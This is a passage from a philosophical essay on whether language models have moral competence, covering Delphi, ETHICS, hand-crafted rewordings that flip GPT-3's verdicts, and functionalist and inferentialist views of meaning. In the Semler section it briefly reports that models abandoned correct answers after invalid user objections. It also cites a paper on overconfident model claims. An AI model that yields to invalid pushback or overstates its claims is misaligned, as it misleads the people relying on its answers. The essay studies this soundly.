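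None of this answers premise 2. Adding more judgements gives the system nothing beyond judgements, and a system that applies Gert's rules is like Semler's rulebook follower, who doesn't understand why the rules are as they are. But the team never claimed that Delphi had moral competence in the strict sense, so the objection refutes little of what they said.

Kilov and colleagues make a related point about premise 3. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call that mathematical competence. They think Delphi similarly predicts moral judgments without moral competence. The comparison shows that accurate prediction isn't the same as competence, but not that a good predictor lacks competence. The formula for Delphi's training specifies what the network had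 to match, but not how. GPT-3 seems to have learned to add by predicting text, and a network might likewise learn to predict what people say about injured cyclists by keeping track of who is hurt and who could help.

### When rewording changed the verdict

Early evidence on how models made moral judgements was unfavourable. Much of it used the ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* to test whether models could predict widely shared moral judgements. Its items cover justice, well-being, duties, virtues and common-sense morality. A typical common-sense item is one sentence about something the speaker did, and the model has to decide whether it was wrong.

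Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022), in *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, first raised GPT-3's score on these sentences by changing how they chose the examples in its prompt. The usual prompt contained 32 labelled examples chosen at random. When they instead favoured examples that shared important words with the sentence in question, GPT-3 got 94.5% right, slightly above human workers' 93.7%.

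The largest group of human errors came from different assumptions about the situation, and some came from clicking the wrong button. GPT-3 made stranger errors. It classified packing clothes, gifts and a dog into a suitcase as acceptable, and breaking a piñata horse's back with a bat as wrong. More than half of its errors were on sentences that every human worker had labelled correctly.

Albrecht and colleagues could also change GPT-3's verdict by rewording a sentence. GPT-3 correctly accepted pouring hot coffee into a cup, but did not accept dumping burning hot coffee into a cup. It correctly condemned a man who drove home although his friends insisted he was too drunk, but no longer condemned him when the sentence added that he had therefore driven extremely slowly and carefully. Other people judged that the rewording left the meaning and the right answer largely unchanged. The researchers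 concluded that GPT-3 was responding to words rather than to the concepts people use in moral judgement.

This is convincing for the coffee example, since only the tone differs. The drunk driver example is less clear, because driving slowly does make an accident a little less likely. GPT-3 may have responded to a real consideration but given it far too much weight. The researchers also wrote the examples by hand, looking for ones that would make GPT-3 fail. Their results show that such failures were easy to find, but are weaker evidence of how often an ordinary user would have run into one.

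Their paper reported that some errors got worse in larger models, but that trend did not continue. In a follow-up, *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues gave the reworded sentences to GPT-4, which got most of them right. One of its errors was to treat one inch to the right of the bridge of the nose, where the eye is, as a safe place to poke someone. They couldn't tell whether GPT-4 reasoned better about ethics or had just had more training on such questions. The problem has shrunk but not disappeared. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that trivial changes to a story still flipped about 7% of verdicts.

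Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, gave reason to doubt that a model's explanations are better evidence of moral competence than its verdicts. He presented models from OpenAI and Meta with a scenario, told them whether the action was moral or immoral, and asked them to justify that verdict as a liberal or as a conservative.

Simmons measured the results using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Psychologists have found that American liberals appeal mostly to care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five. Simmons used three different dictionaries to count the words associated with each foundation, then compared the "liberal" texts with the "conservative" ones. Five foundations, four models and three dictionaries gave 60 comparisons. In 49 of them, the difference was in the direction expected from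 the psychologists' findings. In the other 11, it was in the opposite direction, by less than one percentage point. Larger models tended to be better mimics, although the link between size and mimicry was weak among the GPT-3 models.

A human speechwriter can do the same, and we don't conclude that she lacks moral understanding. Writing for either side may even take some understanding of what moves each of them. Word counts also can't distinguish a good argument about fairness from a bad one. But the result does weaken a model's justifications as evidence of competence. If a model can write a fitting justification for whatever verdict and politics the prompt supplies, its justification for telling Ana to stop doesn't reveal why it told her to.

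### Liu and colleagues on what goes unsaid

Delphi's critics mostly assumed that patterns in text leave out moral reasons. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation from linguistics. They argue that language models learn distributional semantics, or which words occur in similar contexts, while morality belongs to pragmatics, the study of what people mean in a particular context beyond what their words literally say.

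Liu and colleagues give the example of two situations from a dataset: kicking a kid out of his birthday party, and not telling one's mother about smoking weed. The descriptions share almost no vocabulary, but annotators labeled both as subversion of authority. A model that groups texts by wording will keep them apart, so it should have trouble learning that they belong together. Liu and colleagues call this the pragmatic dilemma. They predict that a model will handle a new moral situation well only if it has trained on a very similar one.

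They first tested this on BERT, the small Google model that had trouble with surface cues in 2020. They trained it to assign moral foundations to situations and, for comparison, to tell positive sentences from negative ones. On the moral tasks, it did far better on its training examples than on new ones. When they increased the number of examples from 1,000 to 210,000, accuracy on positive and negative sentences approached 100%, while accuracy on moral foundations improved slightly on one dataset and not at all on the other.

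Next they trained two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to give moral judgements, and asked which training examples lay behind each new answer. They scored a training situation *x*ₜ, with judgement *j*ₜ, against a new situation *x*′ like this:

$$S_t=\cos\big(H(x_t),\,H(x')\big)\cdot P(j_t\mid x_t)$$

*H* stands for the model's internal vectors, so the first factor is again the cosine, which here measures how similar the two situations are inside the network. The second is how well the model learned that training example. If the prediction is right, the model should give *j*ₜ more probability as a judgement on the new situation when the score is higher. This held for 91% to nearly 100% of new situations, depending on the model and task. The model answered better when it named the moral foundation first, but the training examples it relied on were mostly no more likely to involve the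 same foundation as the new case. Liu and colleagues conclude that the improvement still came from distributional semantics.

It is doubtful that the experiment shows this. The conclusion depends on equating similarity between the model's internal vectors with similarity in how words are distributed, which is close to the point in dispute. A network whose vectors grouped situations by who gets hurt and who could help would also judge new cases by their resemblance to old ones, and would pass the same test, but the resemblance would be moral. People also judge like cases alike. In the comparison task, where the models sorted positive from negative sentences, only about half of the most influential training examples had the right label, which is what chance would give with two labels. Sharing a label therefore seems to be a poor sign of whether a model has learned a task. It is also unclear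 what kicking a child out of his own party has to do with subverting authority. If the labels are often this debatable, pragmatics isn't needed to explain BERT's difficulty with them.

The proposed remedy is to write down what usually goes unsaid. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference for Moral Reasoning Acquisition*, used a dataset of questions and replies in which the task is to agree with the reply, disagree or stay neutral. One reply is that some people are built that way. On its own, this could be an excuse or an insult, but the question was whether fat people have hard or soft stomachs, so it probably means only that bodies vary. The researchers trained two small Llama models to first define the relevant moral foundations, then state what the reply means in context, and finally explain how that meaning upholds or violates the foundations.

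Models trained this way judged about 64% to 68% of replies correctly, compared with 8% to 50% for models trained to answer directly. When the models had to identify the foundations themselves, accuracy was still above 60%, and it rose when the researchers substituted the annotators' foundations before the last step. This is decent evidence that the verdicts depended on the foundations named in the earlier steps. Performance was much worse on sanctity, which was rare in the training data, than on care, which made up about 40% of it.

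The gain over direct answers is less impressive than it looks, because most of the directly trained models scored below the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. A lack of moral knowledge should not by itself produce scores below chance, so something else had probably gone wrong in their training.

The worked explanations came from a chat model made by DeepSeek. If they contain the moral meaning that distributional semantics leaves out, then a language model supplied it, which would count against premise 2. But the researchers had given the model the annotators' foundations and verdict and asked it only to connect them, and Simmons had already found that models readily justify a verdict someone else has chosen.

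## The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a state counts as understanding because of what it does in a system, regardless of what the system is made of or how the state feels. On this view, a state is the belief that the cyclist is hurt if it arises from seeing or hearing about his injury, and if it combines with other beliefs and helps cause actions as that belief would. Grasping the injury as a moral reason means having states that play the right part in noticing it, weighing it against the promise and acting on the result. None of this requires neurons, so functionalists see no reason to accept the words "and nothing more" in premise 1.

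Functionalism differs from behaviourism, which defines a mental state by the behaviour that follows a given sensory input. As the philosopher Ned Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism*, functionalists also require the right relations to other mental states. Something could therefore behave correctly and still lack the states in question, so a chatbot's good advice about Ana isn't enough to show a functionalist that it has them.

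### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply the same idea to words. They accuse Bender and Koller of assuming, without argument, that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the things it picks out. They point out that people can think about an aphid-sized accordion, which doesn't exist, and that a treaty stays in force if someone destroys the paper it's written on. Their best example is the postage stamp. Stamps could be made of clear glass, or be bigger than a house, or be scents used by intelligent ants. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so knowing the word can't consist in knowing what it applies to. People know, roughly, that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. So when credit cards arrived, people could see at once that a card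 would buy stamps.

According to conceptual role semantics, the theory behind this, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts in a person's thinking. The theory suits "promise" even better than "stamp", since a promise can be a speech, a text message or a nod. Someone who has the concept knows that Ana's promise puts her under an obligation, that her friend can release her from it, and that she owes him an apology if she breaks it without a good excuse. These relations are more specific than appearing near similar words. Lying and apologising looked almost the same in the word counter's table, but their conceptual roles are quite different, because lying is a wrong and apologising is a response to one.

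Piantadosi and Hill argue that we can learn what a model means only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its training data, its architecture or the task it was trained on. They expect text to produce some of the right relations because people's concepts shaped the text, and a learner can sometimes infer causes from their traces, as physicists can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They also cite a 1980 result in which researchers reconstructed the geometry of a multidimensional system from a record of one dimension. This shows that such recovery is sometimes possible, but not that any language model has achieved it, so they also rely on experiments with models. In one, a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour (which colours are close to which).

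Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models have every part of meaning. They accept that reference is part of the role of some concepts, and that the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment lacks part of the concept of a coconut. But people who didn't know that water is H₂O still meant something by "water", and learning chemistry enriched a meaning they already had. Piantadosi and Hill reply to the parrot comparison that models, unlike parrots, have "rich, causal, and structured internal states", so a model's sentence can express what those states represent. They also thought that models probably plan implicitly what to say, though in 2022 this was partly a guess.

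Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply using the example of the word "and", which should be the easiest case for the theory. From "he is hurt" and "he is alone" one can infer "he is hurt and alone", and from that one can infer either part. They grant that this pattern of inference fixes the meaning of "and" for people, and that models conform to it. But an electronic AND-gate has the same pattern, since its output is on exactly when both inputs are on, and it may have nothing to do with language. The pattern amounts to the concept "and" only if it joins propositions, which can be true or false, and they deny that a model's outputs express any.

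That denial rests on a separate argument that models lack the intentions that give words their meaning, and functionalists dispute what an intention is. Without the denial, the AND-gate example shows only that a very small pattern fits too many things to settle what it means. It is less clear that this holds for a large web of relations, which may include something that corresponds to releasing someone from a promise, as nothing in an AND-gate does.

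*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) grants that models have systematic relations among their states, but denies that these amount to human-like meaning, because human conceptual roles are grounded in bodily experience and social norms. This may be true of how people acquire their concepts, but it takes a further argument to show that nothing could have those concepts without that history. Researchers have long been divided on this. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

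### Semler on reasons without consciousness

A model could have the concept of a promise and still give promises no weight. Semler asks whether something with no conscious experience could go beyond having moral concepts and respond to moral reasons, an ability she divides into three parts.

One part of moral competence is noticing what matters. Someone who hears about Ana has to pick out the injury from details like the weather and the luggage. Feelings often help people do this, but people can also learn from someone else that a person is in pain, or recognise a rights violation from its definition.

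Another part of moral competence is treating what one notices as a reason for or against acting. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quick route home and injure a bystander, or take a slower one and injure nobody. He might see that the injury is a moral matter and still fail to count it against the quick route. Conversely, a person can know that pain counts against an action but be bad at recognising pain in people's faces.

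The remaining part, which Semler calls regulative control, is adjusting the decision when the reasons change. Someone dividing money between two people should reconsider after learning that one has stolen from the other. Likewise, the advice to Ana should change if the cyclist only wants to know the time.

Semler argues that none of this requires consciousness. The philosopher Carissa Véliz has objected that an agent must feel the pull of moral reasons. Semler replies that this confuses what usually happens in people with what has to happen. If we learned that a woman had made a series of flexible, sensible moral decisions without any feelings influencing them, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. Semler says much the same about moral understanding, because Hills's six abilities are all abilities to reason and to apply concepts in new situations. (She thinks one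 can even have enough of the concept of pain without ever having been in pain.)

The woman in this example is conscious, though, and may have learned from her own pain why pain matters. Semler admits that nothing now existing has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that such a thing is possible is partly speculative. She mostly aims to shift the burden of proof by asking her opponents what experience provides that information about other people's experiences doesn't. The question is fair, but her opponents' failure to answer it would not prove her right.

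In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she argues that existing models do not qualify. A chatbot trained on human ratings learns what raters prefer, and if they had preferred sexist answers, it would have given those. She compares it to a man who doesn't tell a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him, which is a reason to keep quiet but not a moral one.

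A child raised to enjoy sexist jokes would probably tell them too. Semler answers that children grow up to reflect critically on what they have learned, and that training on patterns and ratings doesn't seem to give a model this ability. She may be right, but she is inferring what happens inside a model from how developers train it, which is just what Piantadosi and Hill warn against. Semler also cites experiments, all from 2024 or earlier. In one, models' accuracy at multiplication fell from near perfect to zero as the numbers got longer. In another, models gave up correct answers when a user raised invalid objections. Trouble with long multiplication in 2024 is weak evidence about the models that proved VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. Giving in to invalid objections is more worrying in an adviser, and a proof doesn't show that models have stopped doing it.

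### Brophy's actor

Someone deciding whether to use a model may not want to wait until this argument is settled. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) assumes that language models are not moral agents and lack real understanding, then proposes ten criteria they should meet to do morally significant work anyway, such as driving a city bus. A model's behaviour should stay within the range of defensible human judgement, which he calls moral concordance. It should also fit the context, reflect consistent values and acknowledge reasonable disagreement. The model should withstand manipulation, accept correction, give people some useful insight into its decisions and work without constant supervision. It should have moral imagination, which includes criticising bad norms. The tenth criterion, trustworthiness, mostly depends on how well the model meets the other nine.

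Moral concordance and moral imagination can conflict. Brophy mentions that a model trained on texts from before the American Civil War might condemn Huckleberry Finn for helping Jim escape from slavery. Many judges of that period would have given the model the highest score for concordance.

An obvious objection is that the model is only faking morality, like an actor playing a virtuous man. Brophy accepts the comparison and would be content with an actor who reliably did what a virtuous person would do. He adds that people often reach a moral verdict by intuition and find their reasons afterwards, so a model that justifies its answer with good reasons that didn't produce it is not so different from us. He argues that responsible use depends on whether the model's actions are acceptable, and that requiring real understanding would rule out most of the advanced AI that companies already deploy.

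His last point shows that demanding understanding would have unwelcome consequences, not that the demand is mistaken. The comparison with people is also a reason to trust people's explanations less, rather than to trust a model's more. And a lot depends on the word "reliably". Whether the actor keeps up the act in new cases depends on what makes him act that way, which a justification invented afterwards doesn't reveal. Brophy's criteria are a sensible list of things to check before using a model, but they don't answer the parrot objection, because he has already granted its conclusion.

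### Block's lookup table

A machine in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) shows that something can converse well without understanding. As Shieber (2007) describes it in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the machine stores a sensible reply to everything a person could type at every point in an hour's conversation. These might be the replies Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would give. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It converses just as Bertha would, but it is no more intelligent than a telephone line carrying her voice.

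If Bertha is wise, the machine says that Ana should stop for the injured man and drive past the one who wants to know the time, and it explains both verdicts well. It would pass any test of Hills's six abilities lasting up to an hour. It even seems to have regulative control, since its advice changes whenever the reasons do, but the advice changes because Bertha considered every case in advance.

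Functionalists therefore have to say which internal organisation counts. A reasonable answer starts from the fact that the table's entries are independent. An engineer could change the reply about the cyclist to "drive on" without changing the reply about a collapsed hiker. In someone who grasps the reason, one state registers that a person is hurt and affects the verdict and the explanation in both cases, so disabling it would change both verdicts.

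The table would also be absurdly large. If the questioner can choose among *b* remarks at each turn, a conversation of *n* turns needs

$$b+b^2+\dots+b^n$$

entries. With only a thousand possible remarks and thirty turns, that is more than 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block considered this objection and offered an amended definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids such an explosion. Shieber argues that a conversation can test for this after all, because no physical machine could pass a long enough test by memory alone. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he used the age of the universe to estimate how long is long enough. He claims only to have answered Block's argument, and leaves open whether some other argument shows that passing the test isn't enough for intelligence.

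### What a smaller machine would have to learn

A machine that can't store every answer has to work some of them out. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12. Its 144 entries don't include 13 × 12, which anyone who knows how to multiply can easily work out. Compression and generalisation tend to go together because a rule that replaces a long list usually also covers cases not on it.

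Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis, which researchers assume until the evidence refutes it. Animal psychologists similarly try to explain a clever-looking behaviour as a reflex before crediting the animal with thought. Some evidence supports this hypothesis. Neural networks have memorised huge numbers of randomly labelled examples, which contain no rule to learn, and language models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text. But the largest version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 29 tokens per parameter, which leaves too little room to store everything word for word. Millière and Buckner conclude that models copy but can also combine patterns flexibly into something new.

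It doesn't follow that a model has learned moral reasons. "Stop whenever there is a stranger by the road" is a shorter rule than one about injuries, promises and who else could help. A network under pressure to compress may learn the shorter rule unless its training includes enough cases where that rule predicts badly. The same model might also recall memorised answers to famous dilemmas but work out Ana's case from scratch.

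The functionalist reply makes part of the dispute empirical. Philosophers can say what kind of organisation would count as grasping a reason, but researchers have to test whether a particular model has it, and for which kinds of case. They can write cases that differ from anything in the training text, or look for a state that is active whenever someone is hurt and alter it to see whether the model's verdicts change. Finding states arranged like a person's would not be enough because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out, two models can have similarly arranged states without being sensitive to the same property of their input.

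### Could it still be a simulation?

Even if researchers found everything the functionalist asks for, a critic could still say that the model only simulates a grasp of moral reasons. In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) quotes Searle's version of the point: "no simulation by itself ever constitutes duplication".

Whether this is a good objection depends on what kind of thing understanding is. Shieber observes that a boy can fake a cold, because he can cough without having the germ. But it would be silly to say that someone who has spoken perfect Italian for an hour is only faking his fluency. Block's table suggests that understanding is more like the cold, since all the symptoms can be there without it. Functionalists think the table lacks the right organisation. Searle thinks a computer program would lack something however it was organised.

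Block also has doubts about functionalism, although he defended conceptual role semantics in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986). He imagines a body run by a crowd of tiny people who fill every role in the organisation of a human mind. It is far from obvious that the whole system has a mind. Functionalists often replied that inner differences can't matter if they make no difference to what the thing does or would do. Block designed the lookup table partly to counter this reply, because in that case an inner difference clearly does matter. Functionalists can still hold that organisation matters and material doesn't, but they need a reason for drawing the line there. One is that the table's organisation limits what it can do. It can't respond after the hour is up, whereas the body run by tiny people could keep talking for as long as a human could.

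Havlík thinks that language models do understand, but concedes that we have no clear criterion for telling understanding from behaving as if one understood. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) attributes some of the confusion to two definitions of understanding, one that requires conscious experience and one that doesn't. If understanding requires experience, facts about a model's organisation can establish that it understands only if they also show that it is conscious. If experience isn't required, the critic has to say what a model still lacks when its internal states play the right functional roles.

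Moral competence in the strict sense is easier to settle, because its definition concerns what produces an answer and doesn't mention experience. A model meets that definition in Ana's case if the cyclist's injury leads it to tell her to stop, through a state that plays the same role in other cases. This holds even if a critic calls the process a simulation.

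## The inferentialist reply

Piantadosi and Hill look for meaning in how a system's states actually lead to one another, whereas inferentialists look for it in how claims ought to: what supports a claim, what follows from it and what it rules out. On the inferentialist view, someone who grasps "Ana promised" can tell that it supports "Ana ought to drive on", that it conflicts with "Ana never said she'd come", and that having heard Ana say so is a good reason to believe it. If links like these give moral words their meaning, premise 2 is doubtful, because written moral arguments are full of them.

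The word "ought" also gives inferentialists an answer to the AND-gate example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye used against functionalists. A person who infers badly has made a mistake that other people can correct, whereas a gate that gives the wrong output is only broken.

### Material inference

Most theories of meaning begin with what would make a sentence true, and count an inference as good if it never leads from truth to falsehood. *Elenchus* (2026), a paper on building knowledge bases through dialogue, explains that inferentialists instead begin with the difference between good and bad inferences and use it to explain meaning. Wilfrid Sellars proposed this approach in 1953, and Robert Brandom has developed it since.

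Most of the inferences inferentialists have in mind don't depend on formal logic. "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" is a good inference and "It is raining, so the streets will be dry" is a bad one, although the two have the same logical form. Sellars called such inferences material because whether they are good depends on the content of the words. Logical words come later and let people state inferences they were already making, as when someone says "If it rains, the streets will be wet."

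In *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom says words like "ought" have a similar function. Someone who goes straight from "I promised to drive him" to looking for the car keys already treats the promise as a reason to act. Saying "People ought to keep their promises" makes that pattern of reasoning explicit, so others can question it.

A formally valid argument stays valid whatever one adds to it, but a material inference can fail when new information comes in:

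- Ana promised to drive her friend, so she ought to drive on. (Good.)
- Ana promised to drive her friend, and there is an injured cyclist with no one else near, so she ought to drive on. (Bad.)
- The same again, but an ambulance crew has just arrived and is looking after him, so she ought to drive on. (Good again.)

Moral reasons mostly work this way: they hold unless something more important outweighs them. A system that had only learned to associate injured strangers with stopping would get the last case wrong.

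### Keeping score of a promise

For Brandom, to assert something is to undertake a commitment. The speaker offers the claim for others to use as a premise and takes responsibility for showing, if asked, that she is entitled to it. According to Brandom (2018), understanding what someone says means knowing what she has committed herself to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives a simple example. Anyone who claims that Paris is the capital of France is also committed to the claims that France is a sovereign country and that Paris is a city in it, and cannot coherently deny either while keeping the original claim.

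A speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. If a driver sees a man by the road from far off and says that his leg is broken, she is committed to his being hurt, but she may have no good grounds for saying so. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses this distinction to explain why overconfident text from models does harm. Readers take its claims as established and reason from them, and whoever produced the text never has to answer for the results.

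In conversation, people keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, and of their own. Brandom calls this scorekeeping. Suppose that a passenger in Ana's car talks the situation through aloud and Ana keeps the passenger's score:

| The passenger says | This commits her to | This rules out |
|---|---|---|
| "You promised to drive him." | Ana ought to drive on, unless something more important comes up. | "You're free to do what you like this afternoon." |
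| "That man is hurt, and there's nobody else here." | Ana ought to stop. | "You ought to drive on now." |
| "He's missed his flight." | Ana owes her friend an explanation, and perhaps some help getting another flight. | "You don't owe him anything." |

The injury defeats the inference from the promise to driving on. But Ana still made the promise, so the passenger's first remark stays on the score and continues to have consequences after she has stopped.

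Suppose instead that there is no cyclist, but the friend texts to say that he has found another lift and Ana needn't come. Again she may skip the drive to the airport, but this time he has released her from the promise and she owes him no explanation. A competent user of "promise" can tell the two cases apart, while someone who has learned only that Ana may skip the trip can't. One way to test whether a chatbot can would be to ask it what Ana should say to her friend that evening.

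People's scores also differ. The friend knows nothing about the cyclist, so on his score Ana is simply late. When she phones to explain, he revises his score. If he then asks whether someone else could have stopped, he is challenging her entitlement to the excuse, and she has to tell him that the road was empty or admit that he has a point.

### How much of meaning is inference

Brandom distinguishes three versions of inferentialism. Weak inferentialism holds that a word must have inferential links to express a concept. Hardly anyone objects to this, but it leaves open what else is necessary, so it doesn't settle whether a text-only system could mean anything by "promise".

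Strong inferentialism, which Brandom endorses, holds that inferential links are sufficient for meaning if these include the links between language and the rest of life. People apply "red" when they see something red, without inferring it from anything. They also act on an "ought", as when Ana brakes. On this view, a text-only system might have most of the meaning of "ought" but lack its connection with action.

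Hyper-inferentialism holds that links between claims are enough to give words their meaning. It is the version of inferentialism most favourable to a text-only system, since such a system encounters only claims. Most philosophers think it cannot account for words like "red", but Simonelli (2023) argues in *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist* that it is the only version that works, and that Brandom's theory, once spelled out, is an instance of it.

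His argument is that strong inferentialism goes in a circle. It needs a rule such as "anyone who sees a red ball is entitled to say that the ball is red". The rule uses "red", the very word whose meaning it was supposed to explain. Simonelli replaces it with inferences about what other speakers can see. Applied to the cyclist's jacket, they run roughly as follows:

1. If the jacket is red, the light is good and the jacket is in front of Ana, then Ana is positioned to see that it is red.
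2. If Ana is an adult, one may assume that she is a capable perceiver of colours, unless she turns out to be colour-blind.
3. If Ana is a capable perceiver of colours and is positioned to see that the jacket is red, then one may say that she sees that it is red.

Each step leads from claims to other claims, so a text-only system could in principle learn them all. But these rules are meant to explain what "red" means in a community whose members can see. It doesn't follow that a system that learned the rules but couldn't see would grasp the word as well as they do. People blind from birth are an encouraging precedent for such a system. They know that scarlet things are red and that nobody can tell red from green in the dark, and few of us would say that they mean nothing by "red".

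The inferentialist reply works better for moral words than for "red", and much better for some moral words than for others. It works best for "promise", "release", "excuse" and "apologise", because whether it is right to use them depends largely on what people have said to one another, and what follows from using them is largely what people may then demand or must explain. "Ought" is a mixed case because it is connected with action, although a model that can operate a computer could at least book the friend on a later flight. "Hurt" looks more like "red", since people can often just see that a man is bleeding. In Ana's case, then, the reply works better for the promise than for the injury.

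Models that accept images come closer to seeing the blood. In *Chatting with LLMs*, Salis and Da Pelo (2026) doubt that more kinds of input would be enough. They think a model would need a different structure that lets it engage with the world rather than just receive more data about it.

### Arai and Tsugawa's case for a match

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that inferentialism describes language models better than its rivals do. They object that the distributional hypothesis offers little philosophical explanation of what meaning is. They also object that it encourages people to describe a model as merely transforming vectors, which makes it easy to underrate what the model does. They add that the best-known property of word vectors, that "king" plus "woman" equals "queen" plus "man", has held less well in models whose vectors depend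 on context.

They also reject the view that a sentence's meaning is the set of conditions under which it is true. They argue that a model's idea of truth is relative to its training data, so this view would make the model's output meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. Theories that base meaning on a speaker's intentions require us to find out first whether models have intentions, and perhaps whether they are conscious. Inferentialism starts from public norms of reasoning, so its supporters can stay neutral about whether a model has a mind and what goes on in it.

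The last point is an advantage. The argument about truth is much weaker. Bender holds that models' outputs are meaningless, as do Hattiangadi and Schoubye, and they won't give up that view just because someone else finds it odd. At most, Arai and Tsugawa have shown that people who already think the outputs mean something should be interested in inferentialism.

The positive part of Arai and Tsugawa's case uses three notions from Brandom: inference, substitution (which expressions can replace one another) and anaphora (how "he" picks up "the cyclist" from earlier in a text). They argue that models handle language in these ways without first representing an outside world. They admit that Brandom's theory of explicit commitments fits awkwardly with a network that computes with vectors, and that much of their proposal still needs empirical testing.

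They also suggest a consensus theory of truth for models, with human ratings as one source of the norms. This is risky in ethics. If the raters agreed that a bleeding stranger was none of Ana's business, a consensus theory would give us no obvious way to say they were wrong. Jürgen Habermas also ties moral validity to agreement, but to agreement reached under much fairer conditions than a rating task. Brandom doesn't adopt a consensus theory even for physics. He holds that what really follows from calling something an electron depends partly on electrons, not just on which inferences people accept.

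### Playing the game and being held to it

Inferentialists could all agree that a chatbot handles Ana's case well and still disagree about whether it means anything by its answer. Brandom describes grasping a concept as a practical ability to tell what a claim commits someone to, what would entitle them to it and what would rule it out. His description includes nothing about neurons or feelings. Marchettoni (2025) argues from Brandom's theory that if an AI system can play the game of giving and asking for reasons, it can inhabit the space of reasons, Sellars's name for the realm in which people justify and criticise claims. He doesn't think the complexity of neural networks prevents this.

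Brandom also discusses a parrot, one trained to make a particular noise at red things. He says the result is vocal but not yet verbal. The noise isn't a reason for anything, and nobody can ask the parrot for a reason for it. A chatbot is different, because a user who asks why Ana should stop will get an answer and can object to it. The dispute is over whether the chatbot has given a reason or only produced text that reads like one.

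*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that a language model's outputs only simulate assertion. Sambrotta (2026) explains in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* that the argument relies on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in line with it. A child who says "sorry" whenever she bumps into someone may only have picked up a habit. She follows a rule once she can break it and can understand a correction as a correction. Adults bring this about by treating her as answerable for what she says. On this account, training a model, even with human feedback, only adjusts which words tend to follow which. The model therefore responds to statistical norms about tokens, not to norms about which claims support which. Sambrotta agrees and adds that good behaviour alone could never show that a model makes real assertions.

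The distinction between following a rule and fitting one is sound, but it is less clear that the description of training shows models only fit rules. GPT-3's success at addition suggests that a network trained only to predict tokens can learn something like a rule, and a network might learn to tell a good objection from a bad one in the same way.

Brandom's account of how anyone enters the space of reasons also makes the contrast less sharp. At first, a creature only responds differently to different things. Other people then begin to treat some of its responses as claims, and in time it becomes a full participant. People already treat chatbots' outputs as claims when they challenge and correct them, so the critics need to explain why this couldn't have the same effect. One plausible explanation is that a child, unlike a chatbot, eventually starts holding other people to what they say and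 is still held to what she said last week.

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that only the human side of a conversation with a model decides what is correct, that only humans are accountable, and that an output has whatever standing people give it. People can use a model's outputs in their own scorekeeping, but the model keeps no score. In his view, greater capability won't change this, because having a commitment depends on occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge and penalise the holder. No behavioural test could detect such a position, and a model wouldn't gain one by reporting accurately on its own internal states. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a model such a position.

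If he is right, his argument shows nothing about moral competence in the strict sense, only about whether a chatbot *speaks*. By his standard, neither a chatbot that tells Ana to stop because the man is hurt nor one that recommends stopping for any stranger has a position, although only the first responds to a moral reason.

Model outputs may also fall somewhere between a speaker's assertions and meaningless noise. Belshaw, in *LLMs are “in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it”*, summarises the philosopher Pete Wolfendale's comparison of them to rumours. No one in particular vouches for a rumour, but people can still understand it, question it and trace where it came from.

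### Leighton's middle position

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, tries to separate what models clearly do from what philosophers will keep disputing. He borrows Huw Price's distinction between two kinds of representation. An *i*-representation has content because of its place in a network of inferences. An *e*-representation has the function of tracking the environment, as a fuel gauge tracks petrol.

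A chatbot's sentence "The cyclist is hurt" conflicts with "He's fine" and supports "Ana should stop", just as it would coming from anyone else. Leighton concludes that models are competent at *i*-representation. It is more controversial to say that the sentence is also about the actual man in the road. Unlike a gauge reading, a sentence doesn't change when the world does, so people have to withdraw it. Leighton's minimal proposal is that a sentence is about the world if people are entitled to treat it that way. That entitlement requires a practice in which people can challenge the sentence, must withdraw it if it is wrong, and count observations and failed actions against it. Others will demand more, such as a communicative intention or a causal link to what the words refer to.

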